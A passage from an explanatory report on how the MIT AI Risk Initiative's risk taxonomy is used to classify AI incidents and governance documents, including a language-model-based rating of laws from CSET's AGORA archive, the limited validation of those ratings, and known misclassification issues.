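The MIT AI Risk Initiative now also uses the Domain Taxonomy to sort reported incidents and governance documents. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) present a web tool that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side for each subdomain. They caution that each incident has only one risk domain, although many incidents span several. This restriction is more serious for incidents than for the risk database, because a framework can list leaks and falsehoods as two risks, while the false accusation above would be one incident. They give no counts for 2.1 or 4.1.

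Researchers from the initiative worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University to classify governance documents. They used a language model to rate laws, standards and similar texts from CSET's AGORA archive against the subdomains. A document can cover several subdomains, so a law on police cameras can count towards both privacy and surveillance.

There is little published evidence on how accurate these ratings are. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's summary doesn't include an agreement rate, and six documents is a small test. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a snapshot of the archive from 23 March 2026, reports that a systematic validation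 study is still under way, with spot-checks in the meantime.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, privacy compromise and subdomain 2.2 are both among the five subdomains covered by the most documents in the enlarged set of about 1,000. Subdomain 4.1 is in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The initiative's summary gives no exact counts. Most of the documents come from the United States, so the ranking is a poor guide to what other countries regulate.

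The initiative also found that the model tends to overstate the coverage of documents that contain governance-related language. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* sets aside the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model did not interpret that category well enough. A similar mistake could occur with "privacy". A law against political surveillance may well use the word throughout, and a model that relies on its everyday meaning could count the law as covering subdomain 2.1 when its subject is 4.1.
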